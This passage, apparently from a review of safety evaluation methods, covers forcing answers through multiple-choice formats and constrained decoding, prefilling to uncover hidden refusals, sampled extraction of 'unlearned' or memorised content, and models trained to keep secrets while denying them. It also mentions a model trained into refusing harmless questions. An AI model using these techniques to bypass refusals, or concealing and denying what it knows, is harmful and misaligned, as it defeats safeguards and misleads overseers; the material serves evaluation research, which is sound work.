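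Neither version of the list tests avoidance. If all four options are harmful, the model can avoid the content only by ignoring the format, and if all four are harmless, there is nothing to avoid. A list with both kinds would show whether a model that has to choose picks a harmless option, but Chen and colleagues leave options of varying harmfulness to future work.

Chen and colleagues also had three models write 300 more Chinese questions each. On the questions by GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 had a broader score of 99.7 percent in the fifth format, compared with 5.7 percent on the human-written questions. But it scored 91.3 percent in the second format, which lists the options without asking for a choice, so pressure to choose can explain only a small part of the difference. The researchers acknowledge that the questions may be more ambiguous. If some of them describe conduct that is merely dubious,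 an answer that prefers one option counts as a failure even though many people would find that answer acceptable.

### What the scores count

The severe score excludes answers that consist only of an option letter. The questioner supplied the text of the four options, so the letter reveals only which one the model favours, at most two bits of information. That may still give away a secret if the questioner listed it as an option to confirm it. But if the options are well-known ways of committing a fraud, the letter adds little, and most of the harm comes from what the model writes about its choice.

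The judge's instructions are slightly broader than the definition of the severe score. The definition requires steps, procedures or information that makes the harmful act substantially easier, but the instructions tell the judge to also count logical reasons in favour of a harmful option. Because the fifth format asks for reasons, some of the 18-point rise from the fourth format could come from answers that gave reasons and nothing more useful.

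A check by human readers suggests that this effect is modest. Two of the study's authors independently labelled 300 answers by the stricter definition, and a third settled their disagreements. The judge agreed with the final labels in 92.7 percent of cases. The human labels confirmed 91.5 percent of the answers that it called severely harmful, so if the annotators kept to the definition, the judge was wrong about roughly one in twelve of those answers. However, the check covered only 60 answers in the fifth format, and Chen and colleagues do not report agreement for each format.

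For the broader score, the judge read each answer under three differently worded sets of instructions, and people decided the cases where the verdicts differed. This score is also supposed to exclude answers that give only an option letter, but GPT-4o's 30.0 percent came from a prompt that told it to give only the option and no explanation. Either GPT-4o wrote more than a letter, or the judges counted answers that were only a letter. The human annotators' rule would have allowed them to count such answers because it included any selection of a harmful option, so only the severe score clearly separates choosing a harmful option from explaining it.

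### Giving refusal a place in the answer

Adding a fifth option to refuse sharply reduced harmful answers in most of the models tested. The table shows the broader score for the English questions in the fifth format.

| Model | Four harmful options (%) | With a refusal option (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.3 | 0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.7 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o | 34.3 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.0 | 1.0 |
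| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96.7 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.0 | 64.7 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 gave harmful answers to almost all the questions when the list contained only harmful options, and to one in fifteen when it could refuse within the format. The model therefore probably recognised the questions as harmful. The refusal option may also act as a hint that some questions deserve a refusal. Adding the same option to harmless questions would show whether the models choose it selectively, but the study reports no such test.

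Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, chose the refusal option in only 2.0 percent of cases and refused in its own words, outside the list, in 33.3 percent. Some models therefore seem to need more than a refusal option on the list.

A safety preamble, a short system prompt telling the model to prioritize safety and ethics, reduced GPT-4o's score from 34.3 to 1.3 percent, as much as the refusal option did. Chen and colleagues report this result for GPT-4o alone, so it is weaker support for their general conclusion that preambles help several of the more capable models.

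Training can also restore refusals. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 210 harmful questions in the fifth format, paired with refusals, and 210 harmless ones. On 60 new harmful questions, the broader score fell from 65.0 percent to zero, though with so few questions the true rate could still be as high as about 5 percent. The harmless examples were necessary because earlier training without them had taught the model to refuse harmless multiple-choice questions too. After the mixed training, it refused none of 60 harmless questions, and its accuracy on them rose from 86.7 to 93.3 percent. The training and test questions had the same format, so it is unclear whether the protection extends to other formats.

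In *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code*, Zhang, Lu and Li (2026) found that using the decoder to restrict output to valid program code prevents models from refusing in words and raises the rate of harmful output. They also found that training models to write harmless code in this situation largely restores safety.

### Forced answers and ordinary use

Critics can object that a forced answer does not represent how a model behaves when it can refuse. If a chatbot would always refuse a question, users would never see the option it picks when forced to choose. The choice may also depend on trivial features of the options. Chen and colleagues cite earlier findings that an option's position and label affect whether models pick it, and that models behave differently when selecting an answer than when writing one.

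Their own data lend the objection some support. They shuffled the options for GPT-4o and looked at the questions where it gave a harmful answer in both orders. It chose the same option both times in 66.7 percent of cases, compared with 25 percent by chance. Suppose that the model had a fixed preference on a share s of these questions and chose at random on the rest. Then

s + (1 − s) / 4 = 0.667,

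so s is about 0.56. On this rough model, more than two fifths of the choices reflect no stable preference between the options. A tester who wanted to know which option GPT-4o considers best would need several orders of each list. For the question of whether it gives a harmful answer at all, the order matters less.

The reply to the objection is that many applications do fix the format. Google's *Structured output* recommends the feature for extracting names and dates from text, sorting text into preset categories and preparing inputs for other software. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* says answers will always match the operator's schema and attributes this to constrained decoding. In such software the model normally answers in a fixed format, so testing it in free conversation would be artificial.

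The reply justifies testing fixed formats, but it doesn't make every such test realistic. A program that sorts customer complaints into categories will rarely receive a question about how to commit a crime, with four harmful answers to choose from. Results from such questions apply most directly to applications where users can submit both the question and the choices. For other software, a tester should use the operator's own schema and the kinds of text the software processes.

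Some fixed-format interfaces also allow refusals. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, said that models could still refuse unsafe requests and that a separate refusal value in the response would let software detect this. OpenAI's current guide, *Structured Outputs*, warns developers that a refusal may not match their schema. A test that uses this feature therefore makes refusal less convenient but still possible.

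If a schema has a free-text field, the model can write "I can't help with that" there and still produce valid data. When every field accepts only values from a fixed list, the model can refuse only if one of those values means "declined" or "unknown". Two tests that use structured outputs can therefore differ in whether they allow the model to refuse, so a report should include the schema.

Some refusals come from outside the model. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that classifiers, programs that check for possible policy violations, can stop an answer while the model is writing it. The response then lists "refusal" as its stop reason, with a category and an explanation. Anthropic adds that the response is still returned as successful, so software that checks only for errors will miss the refusal. Google Cloud documents similar signals for its models, with separate codes for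 safety, prohibited content and terms on a configured blocklist.

Testers have to record these signals separately from the model's own refusals. If a classifier stops an answer, the service has withheld the content, but the model may have been writing it. Someone who runs the same model without the classifier would not have that protection. In a streamed response, part of the text may already have reached the user, so testers have to score that text for harm too. Anthropic also describes sending a refused request to a different model, so testers have to note which model produced each answer.

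### Refusals that a fixed list misses

A paired design can reveal changes only on the requests it includes. Developers and testers usually choose requests they think a model should refuse, so they miss refusals that nobody expected. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, built a crawler that searches for these unexpected refusals. It uses prefilling to get a model to name sensitive topics, then uses each topic to find others.

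The crawler checks whether the model actually refuses topics it identifies as forbidden. For each topic, it has the model write six requests and then submits them to the model without prefilling. The topic counts as refused if the model declines to write or answer at least half of them. A simpler check, which inserted each topic into a standard question, missed refusals that depend on the form of a request. For example, a model may decline to state a personal preference but still discuss personal preferences in general.

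Rager and colleagues tested the crawler on Tulu-3-8B, an open model whose published safety training data cover 36 topics. They report in the abstract that the crawler found 31 of these within 1,000 prompts, but the results by category add up to 30, which matches the reported recall of 0.83. Asking the model to list its forbidden topics found 28 with fewer prompts, so the crawler added little on this model. Both methods missed several kinds of harmless request in the training data, such as a user sharing a dream or asking for a recommendation.

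The crawler was more useful on models with undisclosed training data. In DeepSeek-R1-70B, it found refusals on topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party that direct questions did not reveal. Perplexity, an AI search company, had trained a variant of this model to remove such censorship, and had found none when it tested the variant with its own fixed set of questions. The crawler nevertheless found political refusals in a quantised copy, which stores the model's parameters with less precision to save memory. A refusal rate measured on one copy of a model may therefore not hold for another that users regard as the same.

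DeepSeek-R1-70B also withheld content without refusing. The model normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but before nearly all of its refusals, this reasoning ended immediately. Rager and colleagues saw the same early ending before some short, harmless answers and before longer ones that repeated official Chinese positions. Those longer answers contain no apology and would count as compliance in a refusal score. A crawler that looks only for refusals would also miss them. Finding them requires a separate check for facts that an answer leaves out.

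## Greedy answers, repeated samples and rare leaks

Testing one answer per request can miss withheld content that a model writes only occasionally. Arditi and colleagues, Wei and colleagues, and Ippolito and colleagues all used greedy decoding. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), a framework for privacy audits, explains that this method is attractive because its results are deterministic and anyone can reproduce them. But most services sample their answers, so a user who repeats a question may get a different reply, and a tester has to treat a leak as an event with a probability.

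### The arithmetic of rare leaks

Suppose that a developer has trained a model to forget the capital of France. Asked for a one-word answer, it now gives "Lyon" a probability of 0.70, "Nice" 0.22, "Marseille" 0.07 and "Paris" 0.01. Greedy decoding produces "Lyon" every time, so a greedy test records no leak. If p is the probability of a leak in one sample and the samples are independent, the probability of at least one leak in n samples is

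1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p at 0.01, the chance of seeing "Paris" at least once is 10 percent in 10 samples and 63 percent in 100. It takes 69 samples to reach an even chance and 299 to reach 95 percent.

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, apply this formula to memorised text. They give a model the first 50 tokens of a training passage and compute the probability that it continues with exactly the next 50. This requires no repeated sampling, because one run of the model over the passage gives the probability of each correct token, and the tester can multiply these together. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) extends the method to diffusion language models, which fill in the tokens of a text over several steps.

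One of their examples comes from Pythia 12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters. Under greedy decoding, it reproduced 36 tokens of the continuation and then chose a wrong token, because the correct one was only the second most probable. If it had chosen the correct token there, greedy decoding would have reproduced the rest. When the model sampled from its 40 most probable tokens at each step, it had a 16.2 percent chance of reproducing the whole continuation, so a user would need about six attempts on average.

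Hayes and colleagues tested extraction on 10,000 emails from the Enron dataset. With Pythia 2.8B, greedy decoding extracted 1.3 percent of the emails, while sampling could extract 9.04 percent given enough attempts. However, the greedy rate overestimates extraction by a user who samples only a few times. When the researchers counted only emails that a user had at least an even chance of extracting, the sampled rate did not reach 1.3 percent until the user could make more than 17 attempts per email. Greedy decoding also ranked two models wrongly for repeated use. It extracted more from Pythia 1B than from GPT-Neo 1.3B, but sampling extracted more from GPT-Neo when both models were given the same number of attempts.

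### What truncation removes

Many services sample from only the most probable tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both act like a token mask, but they select tokens by probability instead of content. Greedy decoding is the same as top-k sampling with k set to 1.

The table shows what this does to the invented model's answers, in percent.

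| Decoding | Lyon | Nice | Marseille | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling from all tokens | 70 | 22 | 7 | 1 |
| Top-p of 0.95 | 70.7 | 22.2 | 7.1 | 0 |
| Top-p of 0.9 | 76.1 | 23.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature of 0.2, all tokens | 99.7 | 0.3 | under 0.01 | under 0.0000001 |
| Greedy | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a top-p of 0.9, the rule removes "Marseille" and "Paris" because the probabilities of "Lyon" and "Nice" add up to 0.92. A tester could draw a million samples and measure a leak rate of zero. A low temperature leaves "Paris" possible but makes it so rare that no realistic test would find it.

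The zero is correct for a service that always uses a top-p of 0.9, but not for users who can change the setting, as many can through an API, or for people who run the model themselves. Someone who can inspect the model's scores doesn't have to wait for a rare sample. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 97 percent of supposedly forgotten postcodes remained recoverable from the scores of one unlearned model.

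Truncation also explains why the extraction rate for Pythia 2.8B has a ceiling. The model can never generate an email containing a token outside its top 40 at that position, however often a user asks. Without truncation, every email would have a probability above zero, and the rate would approach 100 percent as the number of attempts grew.

### Sampling from unlearned models

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, proposed judging a model by an upper bound on its leak probability, computed from many samples, instead of by a single greedy answer. In one test, they used a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter, and counted an answer as a leak if it contained the keyword for the question. Under greedy decoding, the model appeared to have forgotten the books, but the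 upper bound exceeded 10 percent for 38 percent of the questions. With their usual 1,024 samples and 99 percent confidence, the bound exceeds 10 percent only if about 80 or more samples leak.

They found the same gap in tests of harmful requests, where sampled answers from three models were more toxic on average than the greedy answers. But all their samples used a top-p of 0.9, so their bounds don't cover tokens that this setting removed.

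Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, ask instead what a user would see in the most revealing of k answers. Each answer gets a score S between 0 and 1 for how much withheld content it conveys, and

leak@k = the expected value of max(S₁, …, S_k).

If every score is either 0 or 1, leak@k is the probability that at least one of k answers leaks. The simplest estimate takes the maximum of one batch of k answers, but it varies a lot from batch to batch. Reisizadeh and colleagues instead draw n answers, with n larger than k, and average over every possible batch of k among them. If c of the n answers leak, this gives

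1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 2 leaks in 200 answers, the estimate is 1 percent for k = 1, 54 percent for k = 64 and 87 percent for k = 128. For graded scores, they sort the answers from lowest to highest score, set s₀ to 0, and add up

(s_j − s_(j−1)) × (1 − C(j − 1, k) / C(n, k))

over all j from 1 to n. Both estimates are correct on average.

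They drew 200 answers per question on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Content to forget | Model | Measure of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | 400 questions about 20 invented authors | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Another model decides whether the answer implies the correct one |
| MUSE-News | 100 questions about BBC news articles | Llama 2 7B | Share of the correct keywords that appear in the answer |
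| WMDP | Questions about hazardous biology | Zephyr-7B | Correct multiple-choice option, or a judge model's rating |

The unlearning methods include gradient difference and NPO, which penalises a model for giving the unwanted answers a higher probability than the original model did. BLUR-NPO is a variant that ranks the goals of forgetting and retaining instead of adding them together. NPO+ENT, the remedy Scholten and colleagues proposed, trains the model to concentrate its probability on few tokens when it answers questions about the content to forget, so that sampled answers resemble the greedy one.

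These are the TOFU results in percent, with a temperature of 1 and no truncation. LoUK, PMC and RULE are further unlearning methods.

| Model | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 64 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8 | 63.5 | 84.4 | 88.6 |
| Retrained without the 20 authors | 16.9 | 38.0 | 56.5 | 62.2 |
| Gradient difference | 26.1 | 57.0 | 78.6 | 83.5 |
| NPO | 20.6 | 47.6 | 69.2 | 74.5 |
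| NPO+ENT | 24.6 | 51.4 | 71.2 | 76.4 |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9 | 30.7 | 49.6 | 55.2 |
| LoUK | 4.9 | 20.4 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| PMC | 1.0 | 4.7 | 12.3 | 14.9 |
| RULE | 0.1 | 0.6 | 2.9 | 4.1 |

Sampling noise is small. When Reisizadeh and colleagues repeated one evaluation 25 times, the standard deviation stayed below 0.7 points. (They label that model as RULE, but the values match gradient difference.)

The most important row is the control, a retrained model that was not trained on the invented authors. At least one of its 128 answers counted as a leak for 62.2 percent of the questions, because some answers, such as an author's genre, are easy to guess, and the model that scores the answers can make mistakes. NPO exceeds the control by 12 points at k = 128, which is evidence of leakage, but BLUR-NPO and LoUK stay below it. Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail,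 which is therefore too strong for these two on TOFU, at least on average. A question-by-question comparison could still find facts that BLUR-NPO leaks and the control never produces.

*Leak@k* also reports that the ranking of methods hardly changes with k. LoUK is an exception in its results, leaking less than half as often as BLUR-NPO in one sample but more often in 128. NPO+ENT did worse than plain NPO throughout, but this test may have covered only half of the remedy proposed by Scholten and colleagues. They combined their training loss with a rule that switches to greedy decoding when the model is confident, and *Leak@k* describes only the loss.

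On MUSE-News, the score rose from 23 percent at k = 1 to 94 percent at k = 128 for NPO, and from 12 to 79 percent for BLUR-NPO. Repeated sampling also needs a control. When asked for the new number of a Polish bus route that used to be 666, the retrained model gave the correct answer, 669, in the most revealing of 64 samples, although it had not trained on the article.

A model unlearned with RMU, a method that scrambles internal representations, scored higher on multiple-choice WMDP as k increased when sampling was random enough. Guessing could produce this rise, because a model that picks among four letters at random has a 94 percent chance of being right at least once in ten tries. The judge's ratings of free answers also rose, and they are better evidence. The model unlearned with NPO stayed at 26 percent for every k, but NPO had damaged it. Its free answers were gibberish, and it chose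 "Sorry, I don't know the answer" 94.2 percent of the time when that option was available.

Reisizadeh and colleagues identify top-p as the main influence on leakage, ahead of temperature. With a top-p of 0.2, leakage on TOFU barely rose with k even at a temperature of 1, because this setting keeps only the most probable token whenever its probability is at least 0.2. Decoding is then effectively greedy, and extra samples repeat the same answer.

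### How one token leads to the next

When a leak spans several tokens, some can be much less probable than others. To find the improbable ones, Reisizadeh and colleagues drew 500 answers to each MUSE-News question from an unlearned model and examined those that leaked. The answer to one question is £45.50, the price of a practical driving test in Northern Ireland. After the pound sign, the model gave the correct first digit a probability of 18 percent. When it reached the last digit, it gave the correct one a probability of 86 percent.

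Their explanation is that unlearning mainly suppresses the start of the answer. Once sampling happens to produce the first sensitive token, the model is continuing the forgotten text and assigns increasing probability to the rest of it. This fits the Pythia example, where choosing the second-ranked token once was enough to produce a complete copy instead of the greedy answer. It also explains why truncation hides leaks so effectively, since removing one early token prevents all the later ones.

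The driving-test figures are averages over only two answers, though. Prices also often end in 50 pence, so a model that had never seen the article might be just as confident about a final zero after "£45.5". Running the retrained model on the same partial answers would show how much of the confidence comes from the forgotten text.

### Averages and worst cases

The average over samples measures how often a user who asks once will see a leak, and the worst of k samples measures how often a user who asks k times will see at least one. Suppose two models each leak in 10 percent of all samples. The first always leaks on one question in ten and never on the others, while the second leaks in one sample out of ten on every question. At k = 64, the first model still leaks on 10 percent of the questions and the second on 99.9 percent.

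Something similar happened with NPO on TOFU. Under greedy decoding, the model leaked on 19 percent of the questions. Under sampling, it leaked in 62.4 percent of its answers to those questions and 10.7 percent of its answers to the rest. The overall average is 0.19 × 62.4 + 0.81 × 10.7, or 20.5 percent, almost the same as the greedy rate. A tester who looked only at the average would conclude that sampling makes no difference.

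Nor can a tester put the average into the formula for repeated samples. If every question leaked with NPO's average probability of 20.6 percent, 84 percent would leak within 8 samples, but the measured figure is 47.6 percent. The leaks are concentrated in some questions, and others rarely or never leak. Reisizadeh and colleagues therefore fit a slower curve,

leak@k = 1 − (1 − leak@1) × k^(−γ),

in which a larger γ means that leakage grows faster with k. They find γ = 0.22 for NPO and 0.16 for the retrained control.

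They criticise Scholten and colleagues for measuring only average leakage. This criticism applies to the average scores but less to the bound for a single question, because if a question leaks with probability p per sample, the probability of at least one leak in k independent samples is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

### How many samples a claim of absence needs

When no sample leaks, the leak probability could still be above zero. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which n clean samples would occur only 5 percent of the time:

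(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The bound that Scholten and colleagues use reduces to the same expression at this confidence level. If none of 100 samples contains a leak, the true rate could still be as high as 3 percent, and with 1,000 samples it could be 0.3 percent. Supporting a claim that leaks occur less than once in 10,000 answers requires about 30,000 samples without a leak.

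A leak@k estimate of zero can therefore be misleading for a single question. If none of 200 samples leaks, the estimator gives zero for every k. But the data are still compatible with a leak rate of 1.5 percent per sample, and at that rate 128 new samples would have an 86 percent chance of containing at least one leak. Averaging over 400 questions makes the overall estimate much more precise but doesn't improve the estimate for any single question.

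The bound also covers only the exact prompts and decoding settings the tester used. Suppose a tester draws 1,000 samples from each of 10 prompts and finds no leaks. The 10,000 samples give a tight bound for those 10 prompts. But if the prompts are a random selection from those users might write, the 95 percent upper bound on the share of prompts that leak is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 26 percent. With 100 prompts it would be 3 percent. Scholten and colleagues acknowledge that they test only fixed inputs. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) tested invented facts in five languages and found that the verdict on whether a model had forgotten something could change when the same question was asked in another language, which more samples of the English question would not have revealed.

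### Choosing k and a control

A critic can object that raising k will make almost any model fail. Without truncation, every string has some probability, so a model that has no information about a four-digit code will eventually write it. If it guesses uniformly, it has a 63 percent chance of writing the code at least once in 10,000 answers.

Part of the answer is to set k to the number of queries the tester expects. Hayes and colleagues suggest basing it on how many queries an attacker could make, and note that an operator can cap that number by limiting how often each user can query the model. Which queries to count depends on the harm. If one leak would make a secret public, all users' queries count together, and a per-user limit offers little protection. The formula also assumes that the same prompt is repeated independently, but a person who gets an unhelpful answer will usually rephrase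 the question.

Comparing against a control model addresses the rest of the objection, because it measures how often the same number of samples would produce the content by chance. Hayes and colleagues used unseen text for the same purpose, comparing the Enron emails with 10,000 emails from a spam-filter test dataset that Pythia 2.8B had not seen in training. For 4.4 percent of the Enron emails and 0.3 percent of the others, the model had at least a 90 percent chance of reproducing the email within 500,000 queries. Differences in style between the two collections may account for some of the gap, but chance alone rarely produces 50 exact tokens, so even a very large k is informative for long passages. Short answers are easier to produce by chance, as the retrained model's 62.2 percent on TOFU shows, so for them only the excess over the control is evidence of a leak.

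### Unlearning methods that use samples

RULE, a method from Reisizadeh and colleagues, trains against leaks that appear only in sampled answers. It starts from an unlearned model, draws 20 answers to each TOFU question about the forgotten authors, and adds every leaking answer to the material the model must forget. It then trains the model further and repeats the process, for three rounds in total. Leakage at k = 128 fell to 4.1 percent, and the model's score on the other authors was slightly higher than before unlearning.

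This result is less general than it looks. On TOFU, RULE trains on the same 400 questions that the test uses and selects leaks with the test's own score. On MUSE-News, where the training and test questions did not overlap, the improvement was much smaller. Leakage at k = 128 fell from 79 percent for BLUR-NPO, the model RULE started from, to 68 percent, and the score on content to retain fell from 24 to 20 percent. The TOFU figure is also far below the control's 62.2 percent. A model that had never learned about the authors in TOFU would guess right more often, so RULE has taught the model to avoid the correct answers.

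A follow-up paper, *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), introduces PARS, which trains a model so that a second, small model cannot read the forgotten content from its internal states. On TOFU, PARS lowered the ordinary leak score from 26.7 to 13.0 percent, but leak@64 only from 84.3 to 73.7 percent. That is a 13 percent reduction in leak@64, not the 82.7 percent claimed in the text. The paper gives no result for a retrained model. In *Leak@k*, a retrained model scored 56.5 percent at k = 64, and the two studies' scores for the original model are nearly identical, so PARS probably still leaks more than a model that never saw the forgotten content. On MUSE-News, leak@64 was 80.6 percent with PARS and 83.3 percent with the best rival method.

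*STaR* (2026) applies the worst-case idea to decoding settings. For models that write out their reasoning before answering, its score is the largest leak across several modes, including ones that shorten or skip the reasoning. A developer who tests only the default mode could miss a leak that appears whenever a user turns the reasoning off.

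## What a leak or its absence shows about the model's knowledge

A model that writes "Paris" in one of 128 answers may know the capital of France, or it may be naming French cities at random. Anyone who treats the leak as evidence of knowledge relies on three premises:

1. The withheld content appeared in an output under the constraint.
2. The constraint did not supply the content.
3. A control model produces the content less often under the same constraint.

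The conclusion is that the model holds the content, meaning that its parameters store it in some form. Whether the first premise is true depends on the criterion for a leak. The other two can be false even when everyone agrees that the content appeared.

### Content that comes from the constraint

In a multiple-choice test, the options contain the withheld content, so a model that picks "Paris" out of four cities has not shown that it could name the city unaided. Prefilling can also give away part of an answer. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the host city of the 1900 Olympics. Someone who hears that the city starts with "P" can guess Paris without knowing the fact. How much the letter helps depends on the alternatives. A model that knows only that the answer is one of 20 cities has a 5 percent chance of guessing it, but if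 just two of the 20 start with "P", the letter raises the chance to 50 percent.

Sok and colleagues measured how often giving a model the first token of the correct answer turns a wrong answer into a right one. They asked 16 openly available models general-knowledge questions in English, then asked again with that token already in place. Their main results exclude questions with one-token answers, because the token would be the whole answer. The correct first token fixed between a fifth and a half of each model's errors, while a random first token lowered accuracy.

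These corrections could come from the information in the hint or from knowledge that the model had failed to use. To separate the two, Sok and colleagues gave each question two starts, the correct one and the correct one for another question with the same type of answer. A question about an Olympic host might get "P" for Paris and "L" for London. They used only pairs where the model gave both starts about the same probability and would not normally have chosen the correct one. If the hint supplied only information, the model should be equally confident when continuing from either start. The four models tested were more confident after the correct start in 60 to 67 percent of questions.

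This is evidence of some knowledge. Suppose a model always favours the correct start when it knows the answer, and favours either start equally often when it doesn't. If it knows the answer to a share s of the questions, it favours the correct start in s + (1 − s) / 2 of them. The measured range implies that s is between about a fifth and a third.

The experiment also shows how readily a model completes whatever answer a tester starts. Llama-3.1 8B changed its original answer on 74 percent of the questions after the correct start and on 78 percent after the wrong one. Most answers after a wrong start were of the right type, such as a city when the question asked for one. A fluent, specific answer under a constraint is therefore weak evidence that the model knows the fact.

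### A control model for 200 facts

Suppose a developer has trained a model to withhold 200 facts. A tester turns each fact into a question with four options in random order and allows the model to write only a letter. The model picks the withheld fact in 124 cases, or 62 percent. Random guessing would score 25 percent, but a control model that never had the facts scores 31 percent because it can rule out some implausible options, such as a factory opening dated before the company's founding.

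The relevant gap is the 31 points between 62 and 31 percent. Comparing 62 with 25 percent would credit the model with knowledge it doesn't need to answer the questions. If the two models' answers are independent, the 95 percent interval for the gap runs from about 22 to 40 points.

The gap also gives a rough count of the facts the model holds. If it always picks the right option for a share s of the facts and does as well as the control on the rest, then

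s + (1 − s) × 0.31 = 0.62,

so s is 0.45, or about 90 facts. Using 0.25 in place of 0.31 would give 99. The other 110 facts produce about 34 correct picks without knowledge, so more than a quarter of the 124 correct answers are guesses, and nothing in the result identifies which ones. To make a claim about a particular fact, the tester has to ask about it repeatedly, with different wording and different wrong options.

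The control must resemble the tested model in everything except the withheld content. Testing both models on harmless facts they both learned can show whether they perform equally well under the letter format. The control should also have learned the same related facts, because a model can sometimes deduce withheld content from other information. If the control can make the same deductions, they don't contribute to the gap between the two models. A leaked secret does a company the same damage whether the model deduced it or memorized it. The distinction matters for unlearning, though, because deleting a record does not prevent a model from deducing what it contained.

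A score far below the control's is also evidence of knowledge, because a model has to recognise the right answer to avoid it, as the model trained with RULE did on TOFU. Suppose the tested model picked the withheld fact in only 20 of the 200 cases. If it avoids every fact it holds and otherwise matches the control, then (1 − s) × 0.31 = 0.10, where s is the share of the withheld facts it holds, so s is about two thirds. A tester who looks for knowledge only in high scores would take this result as successful unlearning.

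### Models trained to keep a known secret

Nobody has a complete list of what an ordinary model knows, so some researchers choose a secret and train a model to hold it. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters. Each version learned to give hints about one common noun without saying it. The noun never appeared in the training conversations, so the model had to infer it from examples of hints.

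The researchers tried several methods of recovering each noun, with ten attempts per model. Some used only what the model wrote, and others used its activations while it gave hints. The logit lens converts activations from a middle layer into token probabilities, as if the model stopped computing there. A sparse autoencoder splits activations into features that often correspond to recognisable concepts.

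| Method | Models whose word it found in at least one of ten attempts (%) | Successful attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | 0 | 0 |
| Prefilling, no earlier conversation | 15 | 2 |
| Prefilling after three rounds of hints | 70 | 57.5 |
| Another model guesses from the hints | 95 | 54.5 |
| Logit lens, one guess | 35 | 16.5 |
| Logit lens, five guesses | 75 | 35 |
| Sparse autoencoder, one guess | 35 | 12 |
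| Sparse autoencoder, five guesses | 55 | 35 |

Asking the models directly would have suggested that they had no secret. But the other model, Gemma 3 12B, guessed 19 of the 20 secret words from the hints without ever having learned them. So a correct word in an output doesn't have to come from stored knowledge, even when the word really is a secret.

This makes the success of prefilling after three rounds of hints harder to interpret. The model's own hints were in its prompt, so it could have inferred the word from them, as the other model did. The two success rates per attempt, 57.5 and 54.5 percent, are almost the same. Cywiński and colleagues describe the earlier rounds as warming up the model, but giving the original Gemma 2 9B the same conversation and opening words would show how much of the success rate comes from the hints. The quality of the hints is their stronger evidence that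 the models learned the secret word, because a model that hadn't learned it could not have described it so well.

The later study *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) added two kinds of secret. Some models were trained to answer as if the user were a man, and others as if the user were a woman, while denying that they knew the user's gender. Another was trained to follow an encoded instruction in its prompt without revealing the instruction. A smaller model then guessed the secret from the outputs or activation readings. When the tested model was made to continue partly written text, the smaller model identified the user's gender and the encoded instructions with a success rate above 90 percent. Training both male and female versions provides a control, because a method that always produced the same gender would be right only half the time.

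The original models served as controls for the activation readings. Readings from a model with a secret helped the guesser, while the same readings from the original model did not, except for the encoded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode. When a control already has some of the content, comparing the tested model with it understates what the tested model holds.

### What the absence of a leak can mean

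Finding no leak is weaker evidence about what the model knows than finding one. The model may lack the content. Training or an instruction may keep the content out of outputs that would otherwise contain it. Or the model may have the content in a form that it cannot turn into an answer. The table shows the results to expect in each case if every test works well.

| Test | Absent | Suppressed | Present, but the model cannot produce it |
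|---|---|---|---|
| Free answer, refusal allowed | Guesses or admits ignorance | Refuses or answers wrongly | Guesses or admits ignorance |
| Free answer, refusal excluded | Leaks at the control's rate | Often leaks more than the control | Leaks at the control's rate |
| Multiple choice | Scores like the control | Scores above or below the control | Often scores above the control |
| Reading of activations | No signal | Signal | Signal |

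Tests that require the model to write the content cannot distinguish content the model lacks from content it has but cannot produce. They can also miss suppressed content if the constraint does not bypass the suppression. Cywiński and colleagues tried ten openings on the models with a secret about the user's gender, and success rates ranged from 45 to 88 percent, where guessing would score 50 percent. A tester who chose one of the weaker openings could have reported that the model lacked this knowledge.

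A model may withhold a word in one language but reveal it in others. When a prefilled response called for the secret word "gold", the model rarely wrote it in English. It rarely refused, but often wrote a wrong word, such as "secret". It wrote the correct word far more often in other languages. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that training had suppressed the English token but not the concept or its translations. One test of this hypothesis would be whether the model also avoids "gold" in unrelated sentences, such as ones about Olympic medals. If it writes the word normally there, the suppression depends on the situation as well as the token. Asking the original Gemma for a secret word in the same languages would show how often it names gold by chance.

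### Answers that a model recognises but does not write

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for knowledge that a model cannot produce even when nobody has tried to suppress it. They define a model's knowledge of a question by how well it ranks possible answers. Every correct answer forms a pair with every wrong one, and

K = (pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score) / (all pairs).

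K is external if the score comes from the model's output probabilities and internal if it comes from its activations. Knowledge is hidden to the extent that internal K is higher than external K.

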